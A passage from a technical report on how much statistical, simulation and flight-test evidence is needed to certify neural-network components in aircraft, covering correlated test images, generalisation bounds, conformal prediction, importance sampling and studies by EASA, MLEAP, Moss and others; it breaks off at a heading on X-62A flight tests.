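Suppose that in one encounter out of 1,000 the sign is so faded, and the sun so low, that the network misses it in all twelve images. In every other encounter it misses each image independently, 10% of the time. The miss rate per image is then

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.1009

A test of 26,393 independent images would not reveal this change, because chance alone moves the measured rate by about 0.0018, twice the size of the change. However, the system now misses about 1.05 signs in 1,000, five times the objective. If the network missed 9.9% of images in the ordinary encounters instead of 10%, it would meet Pai's requirement for images and still miss five times as many signs as the objective allows.

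Milder dependence between images also weakens the evidence. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between misses in two images of the same sign. It is zero if the misses are independent and one if the network always gets both images right or both wrong. Suppose the network's miss rate averages 10% but varies between encounters according to a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between zero and one.

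| Correlation between images of one sign | Missed signs | Compared with the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 20,000 | A quarter |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,500 | Just within it |
| 0.1 | 1 in 120 | 40 times |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 500 times |

A correlation of 0.01 uses up nearly the whole margin. The twelve images are only about a tenth of a second apart, so the real correlation is almost certainly much higher.

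Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but says he uses the formula only to write requirements, which meet the safety objective "by construction". He adds that random misses lie between the best case, a network that is right on every image, and the worst case, a network that is wrong on every image. He therefore argues that a component will meet the objective if testers verify that it is at least as good as the requirements. Testers must verify this with realistic, dependent images and against all the requirements, including the limit on missed signs per taxi operation.

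The argument depends almost entirely on that last condition. Meeting the image requirement guarantees meeting the objective only if the images are independent, and the faded sign shows how a network can meet the requirement but fail the objective. Once the team also has to verify the limit on missed signs, it again needs roughly 15,000 taxi operations. Designers can still use Pai's formula to estimate early on how good the network has to be and how many detections to require, but the formula does not reduce the evidence needed at the end.

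The team can at least check with little extra work whether the images are independent, if it keeps the images from each encounter together instead of shuffling them into one pool. If it collects 26,393 images as complete sets of twelve, it has about 2,200 encounters and an 89% chance of including at least one of the signs that the network misses in all twelve images. If the images were independent, the network would miss all twelve only once in a trillion encounters, so a single such case is enough to reject the formula.

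### What a video frame is worth

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household, because people who live together tend to give similar answers. They correct for it with the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an average. For n images in groups of m, with correlation ρ between images in the same group,

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

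Forty landings, each with a minute of video at ten frames a second, produce 24,000 frames, or 600 per landing. If the correlation ρ between errors on frames from the same landing is 0.01, the frames provide as much information about the error rate as about 3,400 independent images. The equivalent number of independent images falls to 394 if ρ is 0.1, 80 if it is 0.5, and 44 if it is 0.9.

Recording more frames per second barely increases the effective sample size. If the team records twenty frames a second instead of ten, it has 48,000 frames, but at a correlation of 0.5 the effective sample size is still 80. As the number of frames per landing grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of landings divided by ρ, and only more landings can raise that limit.

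For Pai's sign detector, with twelve images per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 6.5. The developer would need about 171,600 images from 14,300 encounters to match 26,393 independent images. These figures are approximate because the design effect corrects the variance, which Hoeffding's inequality does not use. To apply the inequality strictly, the developer would treat each encounter's miss rate as one observation and would need 26,393 encounters, whatever the correlation.

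The team can estimate ρ by comparing how much the error rate varies between landings with how much it would vary by chance. This works only if the network made some errors. If it made none in forty landings, the data can't show whether errors would occur singly or in long runs, so the cautious choice is to count each landing as one trial.

Even a count of forty independent landings may be too high if several landings share a runway. Eight landings on each of five runways, with a correlation of 0.3 between landings on the same runway, provide about as much evidence as thirteen independent landings.

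The same grouping affects how developers divide the data before training. If frames from one landing end up in both the training data and the test data, some test images will be nearly identical to images the network was trained on, and the measured error rate will be too low. Developers can avoid this by assigning whole landings, or better still whole airports, to one set or the other.

### Bounds that cover the choice of network

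A generalisation bound is a limit, at a stated confidence, on how much worse a model performs on unseen data than on the data used to measure it. Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest such bound, which applies to a network of any size, provided the developer froze it before looking at the test data.

The bound becomes much weaker if the developer wants to use the training data as evidence, because training selects the network that does well on those data. A low training error may therefore reflect the selection and not the quality of the network. One remedy is to demand a bound that holds at the same time for every network that training could have produced. If there are N of them, each gets a share δ/N of the permitted error, and the tolerance becomes

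ε = √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

A network with a million adjustable values, each stored in 32 bits, is one of 2^32,000,000 possible networks, so ln N is about 22 million. With 100,000 training images, ε is about 10.5. The formula then guarantees only that the true error rate exceeds the training error rate by no more than 1,050 percentage points. Specialists call such a bound vacuous, because two error rates can never differ by more than 100 percentage points. Reducing ε to Pai's 0.012 would take 77 billion independent images.

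The tolerance is much smaller for small networks with abundant data. With 10,000 values and 600 million training examples, the same formula gives a tolerance of 1.4 percentage points.

Researchers have replaced the count of networks with finer measures, such as how much removing one training example changes the trained network, or how clearly the network separates the right answer from the wrong ones. These measures give tighter bounds, and aviation bodies have examined whether the bounds are tight enough to use.

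#### The EASA and Daedalean studies

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) first looked into this with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based flight systems. Their first joint project, from July 2019 to March 2020, considered a network that guides an aircraft to a runway. It examined how a generalisation guarantee could be used in a safety assessment, together with run-time monitoring and filtering of the network's outputs. The second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, considered a network that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes both projects.

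The second project held that no guarantee on unseen data is possible unless the inputs in service match those assumed during development. The aircraft therefore needs a way to recognise unfamiliar images in flight. The network is also only one part of the system that produces a landing position. Daedalean's *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021) has separate sections on the network's performance, the detection of unfamiliar images, and the filtering and tracking that follow. An error rate for single images covers only one of these stages.

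Cima and colleagues also warn that a developer who evaluates several models on one test data set must control this carefully, or the guarantee will no longer hold. If the developer fixes the candidates beforehand, the increase in the number of test images is relatively small. Dividing the permitted error among ten networks raises Pai's requirement from 26,393 images to 34,388, and dividing it among a hundred raises it to 42,383. However, this calculation does not apply if the developer retrains the network after studying its failures on the test images, because the new network depends on the test data.

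#### The MLEAP experiments

EASA next managed a larger project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), which ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of European Union funding. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis did the work, and the conclusions are theirs, not EASA's. In slides published by EASA (2024), they describe testing seventeen generalisation bounds, from four families of theory, on fully connected networks and convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

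Before training, the bounds were vacuous for networks with many more adjustable values than the task needed. After training they were tighter, but still too loose to be useful for deep networks. For small networks with large amounts of data, some bounds were tight. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, reach the same conclusion from the aviation cases, where bounds were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones. They also report that, for some measures based on the size of a network's internal values, networks that score worse do better on unseen data.

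Developers therefore get tight bounds mainly where they need them least. A network that takes a few numbers as input, such as the distance and bearing of another aircraft, can be small, and a simulator or an existing table can supply millions of examples. Networks that process camera images are usually large, and every real example requires a flight.

The three aviation cases also showed how far the measured performance could be from the target, before anyone added a tolerance for unseen data:

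| Task | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding damage in photographs of aircraft | 95% accuracy | 41% for lightning strikes, 61.91% for dents |
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | No more than 10% of words wrong | Excellent on Airbus recordings, poor on public ones |
| Reproducing the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables | 100% accuracy | Good, but below 100% |

The consortium attributed the damage detector's poor results to a shortage of photographs, especially of lightning strikes. Even a perfect bound would not have helped, because the network had already failed on the data it was measured on.

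The Airbus speech model had learned from recordings made at a few French airports, and it did well on recordings from the same source. A statistical bound computed from those recordings could have been tight and correct for French traffic while providing no information about traffic elsewhere in Europe. The consortium suspected that the model had overfitted, learning peculiarities of its training data such as the microphones and background noise.

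The ACAS Xu case is unusual because a table already gives the correct answer for about 600 million possible inputs, and the network's purpose is to store those answers in less space. Developers can check the network directly against the table. With camera images, someone has to label each one, and the label may be wrong. The consortium found a wrongly labelled example while analysing a heartbeat classifier that served as a practice case. If 1% of the labels in a test data set are wrong, developers cannot use it to establish an error rate far below 1% until they correct those labels.

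#### Adding proofs to the bound

Engineers can use formal verification to get more evidence from each test image. They prove mathematically that the network's answer stays the same for every image within a small distance of the one tested. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) uses such proofs to improve generalisation bounds from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory. The paper is motivated by the observation that the number of test points needed is often impractical even for small problems. The improvement is proportional to the probability that an input in service falls inside a region covered by a proof.

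For images, that probability may be very small. The MLEAP consortium tried to prove the stability of a network that recognises craters in space photographs. When every pixel could vary by one step of brightness, two methods of proof succeeded for 1,129 and 1,212 of 1,312 images. When the pixels could vary by two steps, the methods succeeded for only 72 and 157. The consortium did not know whether the network becomes unstable or the methods are too coarse to prove its stability. Either way, two consecutive frames from a moving aircraft differ by much more than two steps of brightness.

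In *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, a talk for the avionics company Collins Aerospace, Clavière proposes replacing the statistical bound with a mathematical proof, so that the limit on the error needs no confidence level. The crater results suggest that this is more promising for networks with a handful of inputs than for networks that process camera images.

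### Prediction ranges with a known success rate

The bounds so far concern how often a network is wrong. Conformal prediction uses the network's past errors to put a range around each new answer, with a guaranteed average rate at which the ranges contain the truth. Galibert and colleagues list it, along with hypothesis tests and simulation, among the analyses that can supplement generalisation bounds.

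Suppose a neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway centreline, and the team wants a range that contains the true distance throughout 95% of approaches. The team freezes the network and flies 99 calibration approaches, none of which it used for training, while an accurate satellite receiver records the true position. It notes the network's largest error on each approach, sorts the 99 errors and takes the 95th smallest, which might be 4 metres. In service, the system reports its estimate plus or minus 4 metres.

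The 95% figure comes from ranking the largest error on a new approach together with the largest errors on the 99 calibration approaches. If the new approach is of the same kind as the calibration approaches, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95, in which case the range contains the true position throughout the approach. The argument assumes nothing about the distribution of the errors or the size of the network, but a poor network gets a wide range.

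In general, with n calibration approaches and a permitted failure rate of α, the team takes the kth smallest error, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

For a runway detector that draws a box around the runway, the error can be the number of pixels the box must grow to contain the whole runway. The team then enlarges every box by the kth smallest of these errors.

If k is greater than n, the team does not have enough data for any finite range. A 95% range needs at least 19 approaches, and a 99.9% range needs 999. Conformal prediction therefore still needs a very large data set to cover rare failures. For a hazardous failure, with a limit of one in ten million, the team would need about ten million approaches.

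The guarantee is also weaker than a confidence bound in one respect, because the 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. Some sets happen to contain small errors and produce a range that is too narrow. With 99 approaches, there is about a 5% chance that the range will contain the true value on fewer than 91% of future approaches. With thirty approaches, the rule selects the largest error, and the range contains the true value 96.8% of the time on average. The distribution-free tolerance bound gives the same range from the same data, but it supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the range will contain the true value on at least 90% of future approaches.

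The guarantee is also an average over conditions. Suppose 90% of approaches take place in good light, where the range is right 98% of the time, and 10% take place in low sun, where it is right 68% of the time. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.95, which meets the guarantee, but in low sun the range is still wrong about one time in three. The team can calibrate separately for low sun, but it then needs at least 19 calibration approaches in low sun, and it has the fewest flights in rare conditions.

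Finally, the guarantee holds only if operation resembles calibration. If the operator moves to an airport where 30% of approaches face a low sun, the same range is right only 89% of the time. A different camera or a runway with worn markings may lower the rate further, and the method does not detect such changes. The ranking argument also fails if the team calibrates on 24,000 video frames from forty landings as if they were separate trials, because a new landing is not just one more frame of the same kind. The example therefore uses one error per approach.

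### Whether these are guarantees at all

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that existing methods cannot deliver provable guarantees for learned systems in safety-critical use. Proof by constraint solvers gives definite answers but works only for small networks. Methods that compute approximate limits can handle up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while networks in real systems have millions. Testing works on networks of any size, but popular measures of test coverage, such as the share of neurons that the tests activate, correlate only weakly with the faults found.

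They also see a difference between neural networks and conventional software. An assessor may reasonably give some probability to a conventional program being free of faults, and can base an argument on that probability. But failures are so easy to find in neural networks that it isn't credible to suppose one is free of faults.

The criticism goes too far as a statement about all existing methods. Hoeffding's inequality gives a proven guarantee for a network of any size if the test images are independent and representative, but nobody can prove that a particular set of images meets those conditions. Bensalem and colleagues accept a statistical guarantee as the goal because they consider certainty infeasible in an unpredictable environment. They want to state, with confidence greater than 1 − δ, that the probability of error is at most ε, the same form of claim as Pai's.

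They propose to reach it by verifying the system in two steps. Engineers first analyse and test the whole system, largely in simulation, to find out how its parts interact and where the risks are. They then analyse the learned component in detail and use its statistical guarantees to derive guarantees for the whole system. If the component's failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere, its overall error rate is enough for this. If they are related, engineers need to know how reliable the component is on each particular input. In Pai's braking system, for example, the overall miss rate per image did not determine how many signs the system would miss.

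Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a network alone can provide the guarantee for the component itself, so they add a monitor that checks every input. The developer records how the network represents each known example internally, groups similar examples and draws a box around each group. Positive boxes contain examples that the network got right, and negative boxes contain examples that it got wrong. In service, the monitor accepts the network's answer if the new example falls in a positive box and rejects it if the example falls in a negative one. Rejecting every answer would make the network perfectly safe, but it would also make the network useless.

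The developer then computes two kinds of bound. The first limits the probability of error within each box, using Hoeffding's inequality or a similar method. The second concerns how likely a future input is to fall within the boxes, where the monitor can judge it with confidence. Together they should give a single limit for the monitored network, but Bensalem and colleagues leave the derivation to future work and do not report computing this limit for any system.

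The plan also needs a lot of data, because each box needs its own evidence. If a developer spreads 26,393 test images evenly over 1,000 boxes, each box gets about 26. Even if the network makes no mistakes in a given box, the 95% upper limit on its error rate there is about 11%. If the limits must hold in all 1,000 boxes at once, each rises to about 32%. The developer also cannot reuse the examples it drew the boxes around, since it chose the boxes to fit them. And because each box collects similar images, the 26 in one box may well be consecutive frames from a single landing.

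## Evidence from simulation

Simulation removes many of the limits that make test data scarce. Engineers can repeat a near-collision as often as they want without risking an aircraft or crew, and they can run simulations on many computers at once. In the simplest method, Monte Carlo simulation, they draw conditions at random in the same proportions as in real operation, run the system in each, and estimate the probability of failure by dividing the number of failures by the number of runs.

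### The cost of plain simulation

The precision of this estimate depends almost entirely on how many failures occur. For n runs and a failure probability of p,

relative standard error = √((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(np)

In n runs with failure probability p, the expected number of failures is np, and estimating p with a standard error of 10% of its value requires np to be about 100. If the system fails once in a million runs, that takes 100 million runs. The estimate would still fall within 10% of p only about two times in three, and raising that to 95% takes about 384 million runs. If each run is a one-minute approach simulated in real time, 100 million runs would take one computer 190 years, or a thousand computers ten weeks.

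Putting an upper limit on the failure probability takes fewer simulation runs than estimating the probability itself. By the rule of three, 3 million runs without a failure support an upper limit of one in a million per run at 95% confidence.

Published studies of learned controllers can be much smaller. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (Sayyed and Sinha, 2026) simulates an F-18 recovering from a spin. A learned policy gives the main commands to the control surfaces, and a conventional controller corrects them when the error grows. In 1,000 runs with random starting airspeeds, angles and rotation rates, the aircraft had to settle within 2 degrees of a 20-degree angle of attack. Most final errors were within half a degree.

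Sayyed and Sinha do not give a failure count for these runs. If all 1,000 ended within tolerance, the controller's failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the study's starting conditions, which the program drew uniformly from fixed ranges rather than in the proportions pilots would meet. Sayyed and Sinha note that the runs did not test errors in the aerodynamic model or different disturbances. The results also come from a single training run, so they might not hold for another policy trained in the same way.

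### Sampling dangerous conditions more often

Most runs in a plain simulation are uneventful. Importance sampling means testing dangerous cases more often than they occur, then weighting the results back to real frequencies. Let p(x) be the probability of condition x in service and q(x) its probability in the test. The weight and the estimate are

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

estimated failure probability = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)

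where f is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. A condition that the team tests a thousand times too often gets a weight of one thousandth.

Suppose a landing system meets a severe gust on one approach in 10,000 and fails on 1% of those approaches. The team simulates 20,000 approaches and puts a severe gust in half of them.

| | Ordinary approaches | Approaches with a severe gust |
|---|---|---|
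| Share in service | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| Share in the test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 1.9998 | 0.0002 |
| Runs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 0 | 100 |

The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 10%. Plain simulation would need 100 million runs, 5,000 times as many, for the same precision.

### A confidence bound on the weighted estimate

The usual approximate 99% confidence interval extends 2.58 standard errors on each side of the estimate, here from 0.74 to 1.26 in a million. It reflects only the spread in the team's results. No ordinary approach failed, so the interval is calculated as if ordinary approaches never fail.

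A stricter bound allows for failures that have not yet appeared. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one for weighted results from the empirical Bernstein inequality. For independent results between zero and b, a standard version of the inequality gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

true average ≤ m + √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

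Here m is the average of the weighted results and V is their variance. The last term depends on b, the largest value a weighted result could take, whether or not it occurred. In the gust example, a failed gusty approach counts as 0.0002, but a failed ordinary approach would count as 1.9998, so b is 1.9998.

If the team has independent grounds for ruling out failures on ordinary approaches, b is 0.0002 and the 95% upper limit is about 1.4 in a million. Without such grounds, b is 1.9998 and the limit is about 860 in a million. In that case, plain simulation would have given a lower limit of 150 in a million after 20,000 runs without a failure.

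The difference comes from the 10,000 ordinary runs. Even with no failures, these runs cannot exclude a failure rate of 300 in a million on ordinary approaches, which make up almost all approaches in service. The 5,000-fold reduction therefore depends on knowing where failures occur. The team may know this from physics or from millions of runs of a faster simulator, but it has to justify that knowledge separately.

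Dietrich and colleagues take a set of starting conditions that a simplified model predicts to be safe, and compute an upper limit on the probability that a system starting from them fails in a more realistic simulator. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an account of this work by the Norwegian assurance company DNV, describes three steps. First, a statistical model estimates from a limited number of runs where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies. The team then concentrates its tests on the unsafe side. Finally, it weights the results and computes the upper limit.

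In the second step, the team reserves some of its runs for conditions in their normal proportions. DNV calls this a defensive mixture. If a share α of the runs is targeted, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). This limit is 2 when half the runs are targeted and 10 when 90% are. Without normal runs, a condition that the targeting rarely selects could have a very large weight, and b would have no useful limit.

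The two test cases were a car braking behind another car and a small drone staying within a range of heights. The car's failures were in a small region near the edge of the supposedly safe set. In both cases, the weighted estimate varied less than the estimate from plain simulation, and the bounds were tighter.

### When the sampling misses a failure

Now suppose the landing system has a second weakness. On one approach in 100,000, low sun falls on worn runway markings, and the system fails on half of these approaches. This adds five failures in a million approaches to the one from gusts, so the true failure rate is six in a million.

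The 10,000 ordinary runs have only about a 5% chance of including such a failure. In the other 95% of studies, the team reports a failure rate of one in a million, a sixth of the true rate, with a standard error of 10%. When the failure does appear, its weight of almost 2 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million, about 17 times the true rate. The estimate is correct when averaged over many studies, as expected, but nearly every study underestimates the failure rate, and the team cannot detect this from its results.

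*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black Box Systems* warns that, for physical systems driven by AI, importance sampling can seriously underestimate a risk without any diagnostic detecting it. Engineers usually choose the test distribution by shifting the parameters of the original one, for instance by raising the average wind speed, which makes such an underestimate more likely. In *Semantic Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking*, Hansen, Wrage and colleagues note that this method is ineffective when the conditions that cause failure lie in separate regions. For example, if both strong wind and low sun can cause failures, raising the average wind speed will not produce more tests with low sun.

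A system with a learned component is likely to have separate failure regions, because a network can fail for reasons unrelated to each other or to anything its designers would consider difficult. This is one reason to search for failures before estimating their probability.

### Searching for the most likely failure

In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement-learning program controls the environment and searches for disturbances that make the system fail. At each step it chooses a disturbance and receives a score equal to the logarithm of that disturbance's likelihood. If the run ends without a failure, it receives a large penalty, which grows with the distance from failure. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the whole sequence's likelihood, so the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure has the highest total score.

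In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) tested a neural network that uses camera images to keep a simulated Cessna Caravan on a taxiway. Once a second, the network receives an image reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and its output moves the rudder. They first ran 400 ordinary simulations in four kinds of cloud, with the aircraft starting up to 5 metres from the centreline and up to 20 degrees off the correct heading. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline and never more than about a metre away.

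The search then altered the images. For each image, a verification tool computed the pattern of small brightness changes that would push the rudder furthest, and the search chose the size of the changes. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the search found no failure with changes of up to 0.027. At 0.028, it steered the aircraft more than 10 metres off the centreline in 26 steps, and at 0.040 it did so in 11.

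The failures do not contradict the 400 clean runs, which support a failure rate below 0.75% for undisturbed images, at 95% confidence. The search shows that a sequence of bad images exists, but dirt and shadows do not produce the worst pattern 26 times in a row. The likelihood in the score depends only on the largest change to a pixel, so a worst-case pattern counts as no less likely than a harmless one with the same largest change. Julian and colleagues found an explainable cause for the failures, which engineers can act on, but nobody can convert the score into a failure rate per taxi operation.

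A search for failures that finds none does not support a confidence bound, because the program chose its runs deliberately and they are not a random sample of operation. Such a search is better suited to finding failures so that they can be fixed. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) wrote runway scenarios in a language for generating random scenes, used them to look for failures in an experimental Boeing taxiing system, and then debugged and retrained its network.

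Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, measured how much the two goals differ. Their method combines three rules for choosing the next run: exploring where least is known, refining the edge of a known failure region, and sampling inside that region. They tested the rules separately and together on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions and a known answer, using 90 runs each time.

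| Rule for choosing runs | Runs that failed | Error in the estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | 4% | 4% |
| Refine the edge | 41% | 94% |
| Sample inside the failure region | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

The rule that found the most failures estimated their probability poorly. Refining the edges of failure regions gave an even worse estimate because it tended to stay with one region. Exploration found few failures but estimated their probability almost as well as the full method.

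### Xwing's runway detector

Moss and colleagues applied the full method to a runway detector built by Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft. The X-Plane flight simulator produced each image from two numbers, the approach angle and the distance to the runway. The assumed operating conditions were angles near 3 degrees and distances up to 4 nautical miles, with shorter distances more likely. A failure meant that the detector missed the runway.

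After each round of three runs, the program fitted a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts whether the detector will fail at a given angle and distance. After 333 rounds, the detector had failed in 571 of the 999 runs. To estimate the probability of failure, the program used the surrogate to predict the outcome at each of 250,000 grid points and weighted each point by its likelihood in operation. The estimate was 5.8 failures in 1,000. At that rate, plain simulation would have produced about six failures in 999 runs.

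On three artificial problems with known answers, the estimate was within 1% of the truth after 999 runs. For the detector, the true answer is unknown, and Moss and colleagues report no confidence interval. Their formula for an interval applies only to systems whose failures are partly random. For a frozen network, the uncertainty lies in the surrogate, which may have missed a failure region or misplaced its edge. Six failures in 999 plain runs would have given a much rougher estimate, but with a valid 95% upper limit of about 1.2%.

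A companion paper puts the result into a certification argument. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, class an undetected runway as a major failure and allow one in 10,000 approaches. At 5.8 in 1,000, the detector misses that target by a factor of 58. They use the result to illustrate what an applicant could do next:

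- Restrict the operational design domain. By their account, the detector would meet the target if it were active only within 2 nautical miles of the runway.
- Improve the network, telling its developers the general character of the failures but withholding the failed test images.
- Fly some of the test points to check the simulator and the predicted edge of the failure region.

The comparison with the target is weak because the two use different units. The estimate is the share of positions, weighted by likelihood, at which the detector misses the runway, but the target is set per approach. Because every approach passes through the whole range of distances, a detector whose misses all lay beyond 3.5 miles could miss the runway for part of every approach and still fail at only a small share of positions. Whether this matters depends on the tracking software that connects successive images,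 which the estimate leaves out.

The two papers also disagree about where the figure came from. Durand and colleagues say they stopped after 33 rounds, and they assume a narrower spread of angles and a wider spread of distances than Moss and colleagues do, yet they report the same 5.8 in 1,000. Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed operating conditions, so different assumptions are unlikely to give the same result. The figure was probably copied from one study to the other.

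A real approach also involves far more than two inputs, since weather, time of day, roll angle and the particular runway all affect the image. A grid with 500 points for each of six inputs would have about 16 quadrillion points. Moss and colleagues accept that the grid may not work with more inputs and point to other sampling methods.

NASA's SYSAI framework takes a related approach to an autonomous aircraft that uses a camera to follow the runway centreline. It fits a statistical model to completed simulations and uses it to choose new runs that will reveal the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. It describes that boundary with simple geometric shapes, which designers can read more easily than a list of failed runs. According to Durand and colleagues, this takes fewer runs than plain simulation but requires someone to specify the possible shapes in advance. An irregular failure region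 may fit none of them. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024), by He and Schumann, combines the analysis with monitors that run during flight. The boundary is useful to these monitors because they must detect when the aircraft is approaching it. To estimate a failure probability, the team would still have to know how often the conditions in each region occur in service.

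### Whether the simulated conditions match operation

All these estimates require knowing the distribution of conditions in service. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (August 2026) check test data against such a distribution but do not estimate a failure probability. Their study, from the German Aerospace Center, used 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations of two networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. One network advises pilots to turn, and the other advises them to climb or descend.

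The method divides the range of each input into bins, usually 100, and checks whether every bin contains at least one row. It then compares the proportions in the bins with a target distribution, using two measures. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match and grows most where the test set lacks data that the target distribution includes. Stefani and colleagues treat values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure.

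| Input | Bins with data | Divergence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach (vertical network) | 100% | 0.0002 | Excellent |
| Difference in altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 | Fail |
| Own rate of climb or descent | 64.35% | 1.55 | Fail |
| Difference in heading | 95.29% | 1.16 | Fail |

The data on altitude differences filled nearly 90% of the bins but lay mostly within 500 feet of zero, while the target spread out to 2,800 feet. Data can therefore cover most conditions without being representative. A poor rating does not prove that the data are wrong, however, because Stefani and colleagues chose the targets by expert judgement and concede that real encounters probably do cluster near small altitude differences. They also found that the chi-squared test, which European guidance suggests for this purpose, is useless on so much data because it rejected every input, including the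 one that matched its target almost perfectly.

The study checks each input separately and leaves combinations to other work. For the turning network, the bins of its five varying inputs form 2 billion combinations, so 1.97 million rows could fill at most about one in a thousand. A failure that occurs only at a particular heading, range and speed could easily lie in a combination with no data. The rows also come from continuous encounters, so, like video frames, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials.

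A good importance-sampling test would fail this check because it heavily oversamples dangerous cases by design. The team would have to apply the importance weights before comparing the proportions.

### What a few flights show about a simulator

Even with the right distribution, simulation tests measure performance only in the simulator. DNV states that its bound is valid only if the simulator reflects the real system well enough. For a camera system, simulation can overestimate or underestimate real performance. Xwing trained its detector on 23,442 real images and 5,000 synthetic ones. The detector might do better on clean synthetic scenes than on a dirty real runway, or it might fail on artificial textures that no camera would record.

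Certification of automatic landing already combines simulation with flights that check the simulation, and Moss and colleagues suggest the same for the runway detector. The team selects test points that are safe to fly and records the position, light and weather on each flight. It then recreates the flight in the simulator and runs the same frozen network on the real and simulated images.

Suppose the system succeeds on thirty real approaches and on all thirty recreations. At 95% confidence, the simulator then gives the wrong outcome on fewer than 9.5% of approaches. With twenty flights, the limit is 14%. To carry this error into the final bound, the team can use

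P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure where the simulator shows success)

Even if the simulation limits the first term to one in a million, the sum is still about 9.5%. The thirty flights alone would have supported that limit, so the simulation has not lowered it. Reducing the second term to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 flights that agree with the simulation.

The flights provide even less evidence about the rare conditions that dominate the simulated result. Suppose the simulator predicts that the landing system fails on 1% of approaches with a severe gust, but the true rate is 10%. Thirty ordinary flights have a 0.3% chance of including a severe gust, so they would almost certainly not reveal the error.

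To get a stronger result, the team has to assume something about the simulator's errors. Suppose that over thirty flights the real and simulated touchdown points differ by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 5 metres. If the differences follow a normal curve, the earlier calculation for thirty landings gives 95% confidence that the real aircraft touches down more than 30 metres short of the simulated point on at most about two approaches in a million. The team then moves the start of the simulated runway 30 metres closer to the aiming point and counts every simulated landing short of the new line as a failure. If the team can conclude from the simulated landings, with 95% confidence, that at most one approach in a million fails this test, the limit on real failures is about three in a million. This combined limit holds with at least 90% confidence, since each of the two limits may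 be wrong 5% of the time.

This is a far better claim than 9.5%, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the assumption, which requires the differences to have no heavy tail and to be no larger in the conditions that cause failures. The second requirement is hard to believe without evidence, because engineers tune a simulator to the flight data they have, and they have the least data from dangerous conditions.

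Simulation results are easier to combine with flight data when the event is common. Suppose a network briefly loses track of the runway on one approach in ten, and real and simulated losses have a correlation of 0.9. The team can estimate the rate from very many simulated runs, then correct it by the average difference between thirty real flights and simulations of those same flights. The corrected rate is about as precise as an estimate from 150 real flights alone. For a failure that occurs once in a million approaches, the thirty pairs would almost certainly contain no failures, so the team could not use them to correct the simulated rate.

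The team can also choose its flights by importance sampling. Suppose it can find severe gusts and fly in them safely, with a pilot ready to take over. If the system fails in 10% of such approaches, thirty of them have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. If none fails, the failure rate in severe gusts is below 9.5% at 95% confidence. Because these gusts affect one approach in 10,000, they then contribute at most 9.5 failures per million approaches, whatever the simulator predicts. Ordinary approaches still need their own evidence, because a failure rate of ten per million in them would about double the total.

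## Evidence from flight tests

A flight test uses the real aircraft, sensors and weather, so there is no need to show that a simulator matches them. But it yields very few trials. Since December 2022, machine-learned programs have flown the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School operates at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The aircraft can imitate the handling of other types, and an upgrade in 2022 also made it possible for a learned program, which the testers call an agent, to control it.

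### Four campaigns in one aircraft

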